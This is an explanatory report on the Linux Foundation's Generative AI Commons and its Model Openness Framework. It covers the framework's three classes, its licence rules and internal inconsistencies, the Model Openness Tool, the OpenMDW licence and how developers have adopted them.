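# The Linux Foundation's Generative AI Commons and the Model Openness Framework

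## What the Generative AI Commons is and what it has produced

The Generative AI Commons is an open-participation group that promotes open source and open science in generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. The group started work in September 2023 and is part of the LF AI & Data Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit umbrella organisation for open source projects. Its main product is the Model Openness Framework (MOF), published in 2024, which places an AI model in one of three classes according to which parts its developer has released and under which licences.

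### What it means for a model to be open

Making ordinary software open is mostly a matter of publishing its source code under a suitable licence, so that anyone can read it, rebuild the program and change it. An AI model's behaviour also depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. A full release would include the weights; the code that defines, trains, runs and tests the model; the data for training and testing; and documents such as a research paper or a model card, which describes the model's intended use and risks. The MOF covers 17 such items, which it calls components.

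Developers can release some of a model's components and keep the rest. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever else the developer releases. People can run and adapt such a model, but without the training data and code they cannot check how the developer made it or make a similar one.

Anyone who can access the files still needs a licence that permits their use. Under *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (LF AI & Data, 2024), a licence is open only if it lets people use, study, modify and redistribute the material without restriction, for any purpose. Many developers attach an acceptable use policy to their models, which lists things users may not do with them. A licence that contains such prohibitions is not open under this definition, even if the prohibitions are sensible.

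Code, data and documents also need different licences, because licences are written for particular kinds of material. Apache 2.0, a common software licence, grants rights over the "source" and "object" forms of a work, and it is unclear what those terms mean for a file of learned parameters. The specification therefore treats parameters as data and recommends CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a data licence. For documents it recommends CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with credit to the author.

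The group's stated reason for writing the MOF was openwashing, the practice of calling a model open or open source when its licence or missing components do not support the claim. LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell* criticises supposedly open source models with custom licences and ambiguous terms, scattered documentation, and no datasets, training code or benchmarks. In the talk *MOT*, Le Hors (2026), one of the group's co-chairs, adds that people convert licences illegally, put software licences on things that are not software, and often do not understand what a licence implies. Some of this looks more like confusion than deceit. Neither source gives figures for how common these problems are.

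The MOF addresses the problem by separating two properties that the word "open" often conflates. Completeness is how many of the components the developer has released. Le Hors words this more strictly, requiring each component to be thorough, well documented and usable without further material. Openness is whether each released component carries an open licence.

If a company publishes its parameters, training code and datasets, but its licence for the parameters forbids commercial use, the release is fairly complete but the parameters are not open. Another company might publish only its parameters under a fully open licence, which makes them open even though the release is very incomplete. The yes-or-no rule makes openness easy to check but loses some information, since a licence that bars one narrow use fails just as one that bars all commercial use does.

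### From four workstreams to two

The Commons' parent foundation, LF AI & Data, was formed in 2020 when the LF AI Foundation merged with ODPi, a non-profit for "big data" software (Linux Foundation, *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry's Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments*, 2020). LF AI & Data (2023) launched the Commons on 21 September 2023 with five areas of work. The Commons planned to host trustworthy language models, provide tools for building and running them, curate open datasets, develop a framework for judging openness, and work on AI legislation and education. Its first hosted project was RWKV, a language model design from the EleutherAI research community that does not use the "attention" mechanism central to most large language models.

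By December 2023 the group had more than 100 active members, according to VentureBeat, and four workstreams: model and data, frameworks, applications, and education. Matt White, its first director, said at a Linux Foundation conference that month that the number of hosted models, datasets and applications would grow. The MOF was then one of the group's early projects.

The structure of the Commons changed several times in 2024. LF AI & Data, the parent foundation, renamed its Trusted AI Committee "Responsible AI" and moved it into the Commons as a fifth workstream. In August it merged the models and applications workstreams. Anni Lai of Futurewei, a technology company, was elected chair and Alexy Khrabrov of IBM vice chair in the first of two rounds of elections that year. Arnaud Le Hors, also of IBM, became the new vice chair in the second.

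LF AI & Data's *Generative AI Commons* (2024), a slide deck for a meeting on 21 August 2024, shows how the group worked at its broadest. The whole group met every two weeks, as did each workstream. Education and outreach alone had 58 people, but the newly merged workstream was already discussing how to improve participation.

In May 2026 Lai and Le Hors were co-chairs, and only two workstreams remained, Exploration and Responsible AI. Le Hors described Exploration as a sandbox for new ideas. Its topics included AI for the physical world and skill certification for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The frameworks workstream, which had drafted the MOF specification, was no longer listed, and neither remaining workstream had the MOF among its stated tasks. Le Hors's talk was largely about the MOF and the web tool that applies it, so the group had not dropped the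 framework, but it is unclear from this structure who would revise it. Le Hors gave no membership figure, and the group's size may have changed since 2023, when it had 100 members.

The parent has since moved further into robotics. In August 2026 it took in AIRSEAI, a framework from a Shenzhen research institute. The framework addresses fragmentation in the field, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* (2026). This work is close to Exploration's interest in physical AI, but AIRSEAI is a project of the parent, not the Commons.

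### Who takes part, who decides and who pays

Anyone may join the Commons without belonging to a paying company. LF AI & Data lists it as a work group on its wiki, which provides a mailing list and a link to register for meetings. Many of the visible participants work for technology firms. For example, contributors to the group's second framework, on responsible AI, include employees of Red Hat and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

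In August 2024, LF AI & Data (2024) approved rules for electing the leaders of its committees and work groups. The rules do not mention the Commons by name, but they appear to cover it. Each member company has one vote, and its representative must be active in the group and have attended at least three of the last four meetings. If these rules do apply to the Commons, an unaffiliated volunteer can help write a framework but cannot vote on who chairs the group. General members can nominate candidates only if no premier member, the highest-paying tier, puts anyone forward. Terms last one year.

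The parent foundation also seems to have the final say on the Commons' major publications, judging by the responsible AI framework. The Commons reviewed the framework on 22 January 2025. It then went to the foundation's Technical Advisory Council, where premier members and representatives of mature projects vote, and after that to the foundation's leadership.

The money comes from corporate membership fees at the parent, LF AI & Data. Premier members pay $170,000 a year, or $150,000 if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. General members pay $10,000 to $60,000, depending on size and existing membership. Universities and non-profits pay nothing. Each premier member gets a seat on the governing board and a voting representative in any subcommittee.

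Amazon Web Services, Intel and IBM joined LF AI & Data as premier members in 2023, and Microsoft and Databricks describe themselves as premier members on its website. Futurewei, Lai's employer, joined as a general member. The board's make-up is less certain because two undated LF AI & Data lists disagree. *Governing Board* lists people from ZTE, Futurewei, IBM, Databricks, NVIDIA, Red Hat and Huawei, with Huawei's Zhipeng Huang as chair. *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff* adds Intel, Amazon Web Services and Neo4j, and lists IBM's Brad Topol as chair. A company can hold a seat without paying the top membership fee. ZTE won one in 2023 as an elected representative of the general members, according to LF AI & Data's election records.

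Some of these companies, including IBM and Microsoft, release their own AI models, so the MOF grades products of firms that fund its publisher. This is a conflict of interest, although public criteria and a yes-or-no licence test leave less room for favouritism than a panel's scores would.

### What the group has published

| Date | Output |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Model Openness Framework, white paper |
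| 2024 | Model Openness Tool, the website that applies the MOF to individual models |
| December 2024 | MOF Specification, version 1.0 |
| March 2025 | Responsible Generative AI Framework, version 0.9 |
| June 2025 | First guide to using the TrustyAI toolkit with that framework |
| April 2026 | Second TrustyAI guide, and a list of open source tools for responsible AI |

Le Hors counts the MOF and the responsible AI framework as the group's major deliverables, alongside webinars, guest talks and blog posts. The group also hosted discussions that led to a governance and security baseline for open source AI projects, now under review at OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation body for software security.

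The Commons has mainly produced frameworks, though it once planned to do more. Its 2024 strategy called for an approved reference architecture for generative AI and a published map of the field by the end of that year, and its launch plan emphasized hosting models and datasets. Le Hors names none of these among the group's achievements.

### The Responsible Generative AI Framework

The MOF is about what a developer releases. A model can satisfy it completely and still be biased, insecure or unsafe. The Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) covers that other ground, for organisations that build or use generative AI systems with open source components. It names nine dimensions of responsible AI:

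1. human-centred and aligned
2. accessible and inclusive
3. robust, reliable and safe
4. transparent and explainable
5. accountable and rectifiable
6. private and secure
7. compliant and controllable
8. ethical and fair
9. environmentally sustainable

The document describes challenges and remedies for these dimensions and explains how the MOF relates to them. LF AI & Data's *Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) Version 0.9* (2025) presents the nine dimensions as consistent with the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and Singaporean and Chinese policy. It describes the RGAF as a set of guidelines, with no plan to turn them into regulation. The Responsible AI workstream drafted the text between February and November 2024. The Japanese edition, *責任ある生成AIフレームワーク（RGAF）* (Demirkan, Zaalouk and colleagues, 2025), credits four authors and 20 other contributors.

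Most of the work since then has gone into connecting these broad headings to software. In a conference talk, *The Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF)*, Schreckengast (2025) refers to a set of "pathways" from the framework to implementation. In April 2026, LF AI & Data (2026) published a table that matches 32 free and open source tools to the nine dimensions and marks whether each tool helps to build a system, evaluate one, or both. CodeCarbon, for example, is marked only for evaluation. The table also lists the Model Openness Tool under one dimension.

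TrustyAI, an open source toolkit from Red Hat, has marks for eight of the nine dimensions, more than any other tool in the table. LF AI & Data's *Navigating the Generative AI Landscape Responsibly* (2025) explains how the toolkit's features match the dimensions. Its guardrails are filters that check the user's prompt before it reaches the language model and the model's answer before it reaches the user, and they can block anything that breaks the organisation's policy. The guide lists this filtering under safety and controllability. It links the log of each intervention to accountability, the explanation of why a guardrail intervened to transparency, and the algorithms that detect bias to fairness.

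The sequel, LF AI & Data's *Part 2* (2026), adds filters that remove personal information from prompts and answers. It says TrustyAI covers the first seven dimensions, but also describes live monitoring for bias, which belongs to the eighth. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests that deciding whether a tool "covers" a heading as broad as "ethical and fair" takes a lot of judgement. Neither guide reports tests of how often the guardrails catch what they should. The mapping is useful for finding software, but it is weak evidence that a system using that software is responsible.

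According to Le Hors, the Commons is also contributing to ISO 42003, a developer handbook to accompany ISO/IEC 42001, though the talk includes no details of the contribution. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and controls an organisation uses to run its AI work. The workstream is also mapping the RGAF to other frameworks, including the AI governance framework of FINOS, an open source foundation for the finance industry, and is considering revising the RGAF to cover agentic AI.

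## How the Model Openness Framework classifies a model

The MOF places a release in the highest class for which the developer has published every required component. Each of those components needs an open licence, with an exception for training data. The rules come from a paper and a specification that sometimes differ.

### From the first paper to the specification

Matt White and colleagues at the Commons published the framework in March 2024 as a paper, *The Model Openness Framework*, and revised it repeatedly that year. Version 5, dated 2 October, mainly added the Model Openness Tool, according to a discussion thread of the same name as the paper on the forum of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The OSI is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software and approves licences under it. At that point, a draft specification by Le Hors and others was awaiting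 approval at a general meeting. Version 6 followed on 18 October, and LF AI & Data issued Specification 1.0 on 17 December.

The paper explains and defends the framework, while the specification states it as a set of requirements. The specification's editor, Le Hors, used a convention from internet standards in which "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reason, and many of the MOF's rules use "SHOULD".

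*The MOF in a Nutshell*, the announcement from LF AI & Data, lists 16 components, and the specification lists 17, because they count a model's parameters differently. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The announcement counts all of these as one component, while the specification separates the final parameters, which every class requires, from the intermediate ones, which only the top class requires. Version 6 of the paper gives both totals, 17 in its chapter on components and 16 in its instructions for classifying a release.

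Le Hors's 2026 slides also give a total of 17, but they count the parameters as one item and include the configuration file, which the specification treats as an extra. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the total as 17 in its literature review but lists only 16 items. The list omits evaluation code and includes "usage documentation", which is not an MOF component. These differences don't affect a model's class, which depends on named components rather than the total.

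### The three classes

Class III is the lowest class and Class I is the highest. Each class includes all the requirements of the one below it. The table follows the specification.

| Class | Components it adds | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Class III, Open Model | Model architecture; final parameters; model card; data card; evaluation results; technical report or research paper; sample outputs (optional) | Use, modify and redistribute the model without restriction; build a product on it; fine-tune and optimise it |
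| Class II, Open Tooling Model | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand how training worked; check benchmark claims; make the model run more efficiently |
| Class I, Open Science Model | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate model parameters; model metadata (optional) | Analyse and audit the whole development process; reproduce a similar model; explore the data |

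Weights alone do not qualify a model for any class. Class III also requires the architecture, meaning the code that defines the network's structure, and enough documentation to show what the model can do. The data card summarises the training data, which users may never see. If the training algorithm keeps its own running state, the developer must also publish the final state, which helps others continue the training. White and colleagues concede that a Class III release is not enough to reproduce a model or confirm all its developer's claims.

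Class II adds the code for training the model, running it (inference) and testing it. Outsiders can then rerun the developer's benchmarks and look for bugs, but they cannot repeat the original training because the training data is still missing. The developer must also publish the test data or, if it comes from a widely available benchmark, name the benchmark and its version.

A Class I release includes the training data, the code that cleaned and formatted it, and checkpoints and logs from key stages of training. A researcher could use these to trace a bias to the data or see when it appeared during training. The specification mentions reproducing "a similar model" rather than an exact copy.

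A single document can cover several components. Evaluation results can go in the technical report, and the data card can go in the model card. A research paper can replace the technical report, or vice versa if the report is detailed enough. A Class I release may therefore contain far fewer than 17 separate items.

### Which licence goes with which component

LF AI & Data's specification treats each component as code, data or documentation and sets out suitable licences for each type.

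| Material | Preferred licence | Also acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| All code, including the model architecture | None named | Any OSI-approved licence |
| Model parameters | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | OSI-approved licences; open data licences |
| Evaluation data and model metadata | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | CC-BY-4.0; open data licences |
| Datasets | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0 | Any licence, or none |
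| Reports, cards and evaluation results | CC-BY-4.0 | Open content licences |
| Sample model outputs | No licence | None named |

Another reason White and colleagues prefer a data licence for parameters is that most permissive software licences do not address the right to modify and redistribute them. They worry that a developer could release a model under such a licence, wait for it to become widely used, and then demand royalties. They describe this as an untested grey area and cite no case in which it has happened.

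Developers who disagree can still use Apache 2.0 or another OSI-approved licence for parameters under the MOF, and their models can reach any class. This seems sensible, since developers were already releasing weights under Apache 2.0 and MIT, another common software licence, when White and colleagues wrote the paper. A strict rule would have excluded many of those models because of a risk that may never materialise.

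Others in the open source world start from software licensing. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the open source lawyer Richard Fontana describes a consensus that developers must release weights under "a genuine open source license". The MOF's preferred data licence could fail to qualify if that means a licence on the OSI's list, but the consensus is compatible with the MOF if it means a licence without restrictions on use. The Linux Foundation has since produced OpenMDW, a single licence for all the materials in a release, which makes the type of licence less important.

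Every release must include a LICENSE file, which sets out the licences for the model and what each one covers. A configuration file presents similar information in machine-readable form, so that a website hosting the model can display it. It lists the MOF version, the model's name, producer and class, and any earlier model the developer derived it from. For each component, it gives a description, a location, a licence and the path to the licence text.

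### An invented release, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory plans to release a small language model called Lapwing. The laboratory first lists everything it plans to publish, with each item's location, version and licence. It then maps each item to the MOF's components and checks its licence.

| Item in the inventory | Component or components | Licence | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code defining the network | Model architecture | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
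| Final weights and training state | Final model parameters | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | Yes |
| Technical report with benchmark scores | Technical report; evaluation results | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes |
| Model card with a section on the training data | Model card; data card | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes |
| Training scripts | Training, validation and testing code | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Script for running the model | Inference code | MIT | Yes |
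| Benchmark scripts | Evaluation code | MIT | Yes |
| The laboratory's own test questions | Evaluation data | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes |
| The laboratory's own data-loading library | Supporting libraries and tools | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

These nine items cover 11 components, which include everything that Classes III and II require. Lapwing has no published training data, preprocessing code or intermediate checkpoints, and its technical report is too brief to replace a research paper. Lapwing is therefore a Class II model. The laboratory would itself record this in the configuration file and report the class, since no central authority assigns one.

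If the laboratory changes the licence on the script for running the model from MIT to one that forbids commercial use, the inference code is no longer open. Lapwing then loses Class II and should fall to Class III, whose requirements it still meets. The paper could be clearer about this. One step of its procedure places a model in the highest class whose required components all have open licences, which here is Class III, but an earlier step rules out any classification if licences are incompatible. The paper also tells developers to leave components without open licences out of the configuration file, which in effect treats them as absent and again points to Class III.

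The stricter reading would encourage developers to withhold components rather than release them under restrictive licences, which would leave users worse off. The paper expressly allows a developer to remove a component and accept a lower class, provided everything left is open. Under the stricter reading, the laboratory could therefore keep Class III by withholding the script, but would lose it by publishing the script for non-commercial use.

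If the laboratory adds an acceptable use policy to the weights, Lapwing no longer qualifies for any class, because even Class III requires open parameters. If the laboratory switches the weights to Apache 2.0 instead, Lapwing stays in Class II.

Removing a document can affect a model's classification just as much. Suppose the laboratory changes the original release only by deleting the model card's section on training data. Lapwing then has no data card, which Class III requires, so it no longer qualifies for any class. The weights and all the code are still available under open licences. The laboratory could probably fix the problem in an afternoon, but until then Lapwing has the same status under the MOF as a model whose developer published nothing.

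### Classes instead of a score

The missing data card would only slightly lower a percentage score. White and colleagues considered "a calculated index" less meaningful than classes, because developers can see from each class which components to publish next. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* repeats this reasoning. Classes also help users. A score of 60% does not show whether the weights are missing, but anyone who downloads a correctly classified Class III model knows that it includes weights they can use commercially.

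The drawback is that the classes don't show what a developer has released between one threshold and the next. The specification's table lists 15 components as required for Class I and two as optional. A developer who publishes 14 of the 15 but omits the data card gets no class, while one who publishes only the six components required for Class III gets that class. A developer who releases all the training data but no evaluation code stays in Class III, alongside others who release no data.

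Other assessments keep this detail. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for music-generating AI, builds on a method by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse that rates each category of a release as closed, partial or fully open. Anyone can inspect the evidence for a rating and appeal the rating. A researcher comparing models would probably learn more from these separate ratings, while a company deciding whether it can use a model may prefer the MOF's fixed minimum.

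White and colleagues insist that their classes measure only completeness. Under the MOF, a model is either open or not, as is traditionally the case for open source software, so a Class III model is just as open as a Class I model. In an early draft, they applied this rule to the language model BLOOM, calling it "source available" instead of open because its licence restricts its use.

The project's own wording often makes it easy to misread Class I as meaning "most open". The specification describes the classes as "ascending levels of model completeness and openness", and the announcement tells users that they can discern "the degree of openness". According to the description of the Model Openness Tool quoted in the OSI forum thread *The Model Openness Framework*, the tool even generates a score.

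### Where the rules conflict

The most serious conflict concerns training data. The paper's chapter on components accepts datasets under any licence, or none, for Class I. White and colleagues explain that most pre-training data is under copyright, so developers cannot license it. Yet their section on limitations states that the MOF requires data to have an open licence. An early draft contains a similar sentence, so this one may be a leftover. The specification resolves the conflict in favour of the exception, since developers MUST provide the datasets but only SHOULD license them openly. Le Hors's 2026 slides nonetheless state that every component must have an open licence, without mentioning datasets.

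The exception is practical, because a strict rule would probably exclude most large language models from Class I. But it lets the highest class contain material that is not open, while the required parts of a Class III release are all open. Someone who downloads an unlicensed dataset can study how the developer made the model, but may have no legal right to redistribute the data or train on it. So even if users have the technical means to reproduce a similar model, as promised, they may not have the legal right. Developers may also link to raw datasets online instead of supplying copies, if they publish the preprocessing code, and those links can stop working.

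The exception is also hard to reconcile with the rules for the configuration file. Under the specification, the file should give a standard licence identifier for each component, but a dataset with no licence does not have one. The paper is stricter and limits the file to components with open licences. Taken literally, this would exclude an unlicensed dataset that the model needs for Class I.

The specification is also inconsistent about whether a configuration file is required. The chapter on components states at the start that a release SHOULD include one and at the end that it MUST. According to an appendix, the file is recommended but not required, a deliberate change from version 6 of the paper. The MUST is therefore probably an editing mistake, though a cautious developer would include the file anyway.

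The sources disagree, though less seriously, about whether supporting libraries and tools are optional. The paper labels them optional, as do slides from a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, and Le Hors's slides from 2026. The specification's table omits that label. Its detailed text only recommends publishing most tools, but requires developers to include any libraries they wrote themselves. The paper's detailed text is similar, so the disagreement may be mostly about the label. It still matters for a developer who has withheld a custom library and wants to claim Class II.

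### What the framework leaves out

The MOF does not cover AI safety, including bias, fairness and trustworthiness. It also excludes performance testing, security, privacy and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. White and colleagues acknowledge that a classified model may still cause harm, but argue that openness lets outsiders audit it. This argument is reasonable for Class I but weaker for Class III, where auditors have the weights but no training data or code.

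The required documents do not fill this gap. Developers must publish benchmark results, but they can choose what to test, so a model could reach Class I with benchmarks that measure only accuracy. The specification recommends that the model card discuss risks but does not require it. The Commons addresses these issues in its separate framework for responsible AI.

The MOF also doesn't cover provenance, or where a model came from. The configuration file has a field for the original model, but the MOF includes no check that the developer had the right to relicense it. Someone could fine-tune a restrictively licensed model, release the result under an open licence and appear to satisfy the rules. This omission is significant because Le Hors lists illegally converted licences among the problems in open AI.

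White and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They designed the MOF around deep learning, and it does not fully apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The framework also depends on developers reporting honestly, and on persuading those worried about privacy, intellectual property and profit to publish at all. They accept that a simple classification may miss nuances, and leave open the possibility of refining it.

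## The framework in use: the Model Openness Tool and the OpenMDW licence

Developers can apply the MOF with the help of the Model Openness Tool (MOT), which works out a model's class from a list of its components and licences, and the OpenMDW licence, which spares them from picking a licence for each component.

### How the tool evaluates a model

LF AI & Data released a beta version of the MOT at a conference in Paris in 2024. Users answered 16 questions and received a score of 1, 2 or 3, the number of the model's MOF class. In the current form, a developer can enter one licence for the whole release, a default for all code, all data or all documents, and separate licences for individual components. Few fields are mandatory, so a developer can get a rough result quickly and add details later.

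According to the instructions in LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool* code repository, the tool decides which licence applies to each component in a release by checking first for the component's own licence, then for a default for that type of material, then for a licence covering the whole release. A component with none of these is not open. Any open licence passes, but the tool displays a warning if the licence is the wrong type for the component. Le Hors describes the same distinction in the MOF itself, where an open licence is a "MUST" and a type-appropriate one only a "SHOULD".

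Suppose the laboratory behind the hypothetical model Lapwing enters Apache 2.0 as the licence for the whole release and CC-BY-4.0 as the default for documents, and gives two components their own licences.

| Component | Own licence | Default for its type | Licence the tool uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | MIT | None | MIT | Passes |
| Model card | None | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | Passes |
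| Final parameters | None | None | Apache 2.0 | Passes with a warning |
| Evaluation data | Non-commercial licence | None | Non-commercial licence | Fails |

The evaluation data fails because its more specific licence takes priority over the open licence for the whole release. Lapwing would drop from Class II to Class III.

The procedure seems to conflict with the MOF's exception that allows training data to be unlicensed. The tool's instructions list several special cases, such as a model card that doubles as a data card, but no exception for datasets. If the software follows these instructions literally, it would deny Class I to a model that qualifies under the specification.

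Each model's catalogue page lists which components have valid licences, which have invalid licences and which the developer has not released, so it gives much of the detail that the classes omit.

### Who checks the entries

Anyone can propose a new entry or a correction, including for someone else's model, by submitting a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's files on GitHub. The website can create the request, or the contributor can download a file and submit it by hand. In 2024, the website added submissions directly to the catalogue. Pull requests leave a public record and let the maintainers reject a bad entry, although the instructions do not specify what the maintainers check.

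Once a model is in the catalogue, its developer can copy a badge from the model's page and display it elsewhere. BAAI, a Chinese research institute, shows a Class I badge on its Aquila-VL-2B model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The badge links back to the catalogue, where readers can inspect the components it is based on.

The class still depends on what the developer reports. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White and colleagues rely on the public to catch false claims. Users can file a dispute through the tool or complain to the organisation that hosts the model. The paper sets no deadline for resolving disputes and no penalty beyond damage to the developer's reputation. Anyone can check whether a file exists and read its licence, but it is much harder to tell whether a published dataset is the one the developer used.

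Developers upload about 5,000 models to Hugging Face every day, according to *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025). The Model Openness Tool's catalogue grows by individual pull requests, so it can cover only a small share of them.

The project's documentation does not give the total number of models in the catalogue or the number that reach each class. Aquila-VL-2B's page has the number 1130, but this may be only a database identifier.

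There is better evidence that many models outside the catalogue would get no class. *The Model Openness Framework* cites a study that found no licence on 64.67% of models and 72.13% of datasets on Hugging Face. At a conference in May 2026, Le Hors said that much of what is on the site does not meet the basic requirements of an open source licence. Some licences limit the number of users, and others forbid military use. A model whose parameters carry such a licence, or none, cannot qualify even for Class III.

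### BLOOM under two systems

The European Open Source AI Index takes a different approach. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) developed it from Opening Up ChatGPT, which they launched in 2023 to compare chat models. The index rates each model as open, partial or closed on 14 dimensions. Five concern the availability of data, weights and code, six concern documentation, and three concern access, including licences. The index's small team and outside contributors write a short reason for each rating and link to the evidence. In the *AquilaChat* entry, for instance, the reason for one rating is that the model's paper does not specify which instruction data BAAI used.

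The two systems rate BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, very differently. In the August 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index, BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, is third in a list of about 120 models. White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available" because its licence, one of the OpenRAIL family, restricts how the model can be used. They call the older model GPT-J open because its developer, EleutherAI, released it under Apache 2.0.

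Dingemanse (2024) explains BLOOMZ's high rating by comparing it with Meta's Llama 3.1. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running BLOOMZ, identified the fine-tuning data and described the original training data in detail. Peer-reviewed papers cover the model and the energy used to train it. Meta released Llama's weights and scripts for running it, but no training code and only a vague description of the data. The licences for both models' weights carry restrictions. BLOOMZ's, for example, requires users to disclose that its text is machine-generated. Dingemanse acknowledges that neither model is fully under an OSI-approved licence, yet considers BLOOMZ's claim to be open source "well-founded".

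BLOOMZ and Llama 3.1 both fall outside every MOF class because their weights carry restrictions, even though researchers can study BLOOMZ in depth and mostly cannot do the same with Llama 3.1. Readers would see this large difference in the MOT's list of components, but not from whether a model has a badge.

Licensing is only one of the index's 14 dimensions, so a model can rank near the top even if its licence forbids what a particular user wants to do. RWKV, the first project the Commons hosted, ranks in the bottom third, although Osborne lists it among models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

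The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts BLOOM in a separate category between open-weight models, such as Llama 4, and fully open ones. Models in this category have weights, data and code that are available with use restrictions. This describes BLOOM better than leaving it without a class or ranking it third.

### One licence for everything

Osborne, a Linux Foundation researcher who co-wrote the MOF paper, acknowledges that the framework is hard to use. Developers have to choose a suitable licence for each component and keep track of licence files in different folders. Users may not notice if a developer changes one of the licences.

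The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 to simplify this. The licence applies to "Model Materials", which means a model's architecture and parameters plus any related data, documents and software that the developer provides under it. Its main terms are:

- Anyone may use, change and share the materials free of charge and without restriction, under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights in them.
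- Anyone who redistributes the materials must keep the licence text and any notices of copyright or origin.
- Anyone who sues over patents in the materials loses their rights under the licence, unless they are responding to a suit against them.
- The licence places no conditions on the model's outputs.

The developer also disclaims warranties and liability. MIT, by comparison, has no explicit patent grant.

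OpenMDW also begins with an unusual sentence stating that anyone who exercises the rights it grants accepts its terms. Osborne explains that parameters are probably not subject to copyright, so some assumptions behind software licences may not hold. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. If nobody owns copyright in the parameters, the developer may need an agreement with the user to make any conditions binding.

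A developer applies OpenMDW by putting its text in a single LICENSE file at the top of the release. This replaces the MOF's advice to use separate licences for code, data and documents. The licence covers everything in the release unless the developer marks an exception. Under OpenMDW's instructions, developers must clearly label third-party material that they cannot license themselves. If Lapwing's laboratory included another university's test questions without a label, it would appear to grant rights it did not have.

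The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of the licence on 28 May. According to *For Approval*, the message submitting it to the OSI that August, the only substantive change came from corporate lawyers' feedback. Users already lost their rights if they sued over patents, and they now also lose them if they sue over copyright in the materials. A newspaper that used a model under this version and then sued the model's developer for training on the newspaper's articles could lose the right to use the model.

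This change became the main obstacle in the OSI's review. In late August, the lawyer Chestek (*For Approval*, 2026) suggested considering version 1.0 instead and returning to the copyright clause once the law on training with copyrighted works was more settled. Reviewers also disagreed about which materials the termination clause should cover.

The OSI's decision matters for the MOF, which requires an OSI-approved licence for code. Osborne describes OpenMDW as compatible with the MOF for all components. But on a strict reading, a release whose code was only under OpenMDW would not qualify for any MOF class until the OSI approved that licence, because even Class III includes the architecture code. Developers can avoid the problem by using Apache 2.0 or MIT for code. Osborne's own table similarly recommends OpenMDW for parameters and OSI-approved licences for code.

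Even with that approval, an OpenMDW licence would not be enough to qualify a model for a class. The licence determines whether the materials are open, but it does not require the developer to release any particular ones. LF AI & Data's specification requires each class's components to be both present and openly licensed. If Lapwing's laboratory published only the weights and architecture under OpenMDW, people could use them freely, but the model would lack the reports and cards that Class III requires.

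### Who uses OpenMDW

In August 2026, the OpenMDW project counted 48 groups of model releases under its licence, from 12 publishers (OpenMDW, 2026). NVIDIA published 30 of them. The other publishers include Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity language models to version 1.1 of the licence, and Poolside, which used it for its Laguna 2.1 coding models. The releases also cover robotics, weather, medicine and quantum computing.

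The project searched model hubs, publishers' repositories, licence files and announcements. It counted a release only if it could confirm that the weights themselves were under OpenMDW. It excluded third-party copies and compressed versions, which would have inflated the total. It did not assume that NVIDIA's May announcement covered older models, since the company had committed to using the licence only for future releases in four model families.

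Some cases still required judgement. For BAAI's OpenSeek-Small-v1, the hosting site has at times listed a different licence from the one in the LICENSE file. The mismatch could also cause errors in the MOT, because a contributor might copy the wrong licence from the hosting site.

The census handles duplicates carefully, but the project has an interest in showing growth, and 48 groups is small compared with thousands of daily uploads. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation said in *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models* that most providers of open source models were still using MIT or Apache licences. The census also counts licences rather than MOF classes, so it is weak evidence that developers are releasing more complete models.

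### Who uses the framework

A few developers have claimed the MOF's highest class, Class I. LF AI & Data announced Aquila-VL-2B, which processes images and text, as the first Class I model. BAAI released the model's parameters, training code and data, including Infinity-MM, a dataset of tens of millions of examples.

Aquila-VL-2B's Class I rating raises a question about models built on other models. BAAI started from Qwen2.5, a language model whose training data Alibaba, its developer, has not published. White and colleagues define the datasets component to include data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. If that includes the original model's pre-training data, Aquila-VL-2B should not be in Class I. If it includes only the data that BAAI used, a Class I model can be built on one that outsiders cannot audit.

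Moxin 7B avoids this difficulty because its developers trained it from scratch. In *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), they claim Class I for the model and report releasing the pre-training code, the training and fine-tuning data, and the intermediate and final checkpoints.

Researchers have also used the MOF to classify other people's models. *MultiFinBen* (2025), a test of language models on financial tasks, places most of the models it covers in Class III and only one, llava-v1.6-vicuna-13b, in Class II. The Class II rating looks doubtful because the model derives from Meta's Llama 2, whose licence White and colleagues say is not open source because it restricts use. If those restrictions carry over to the derived weights, the model should have no class.

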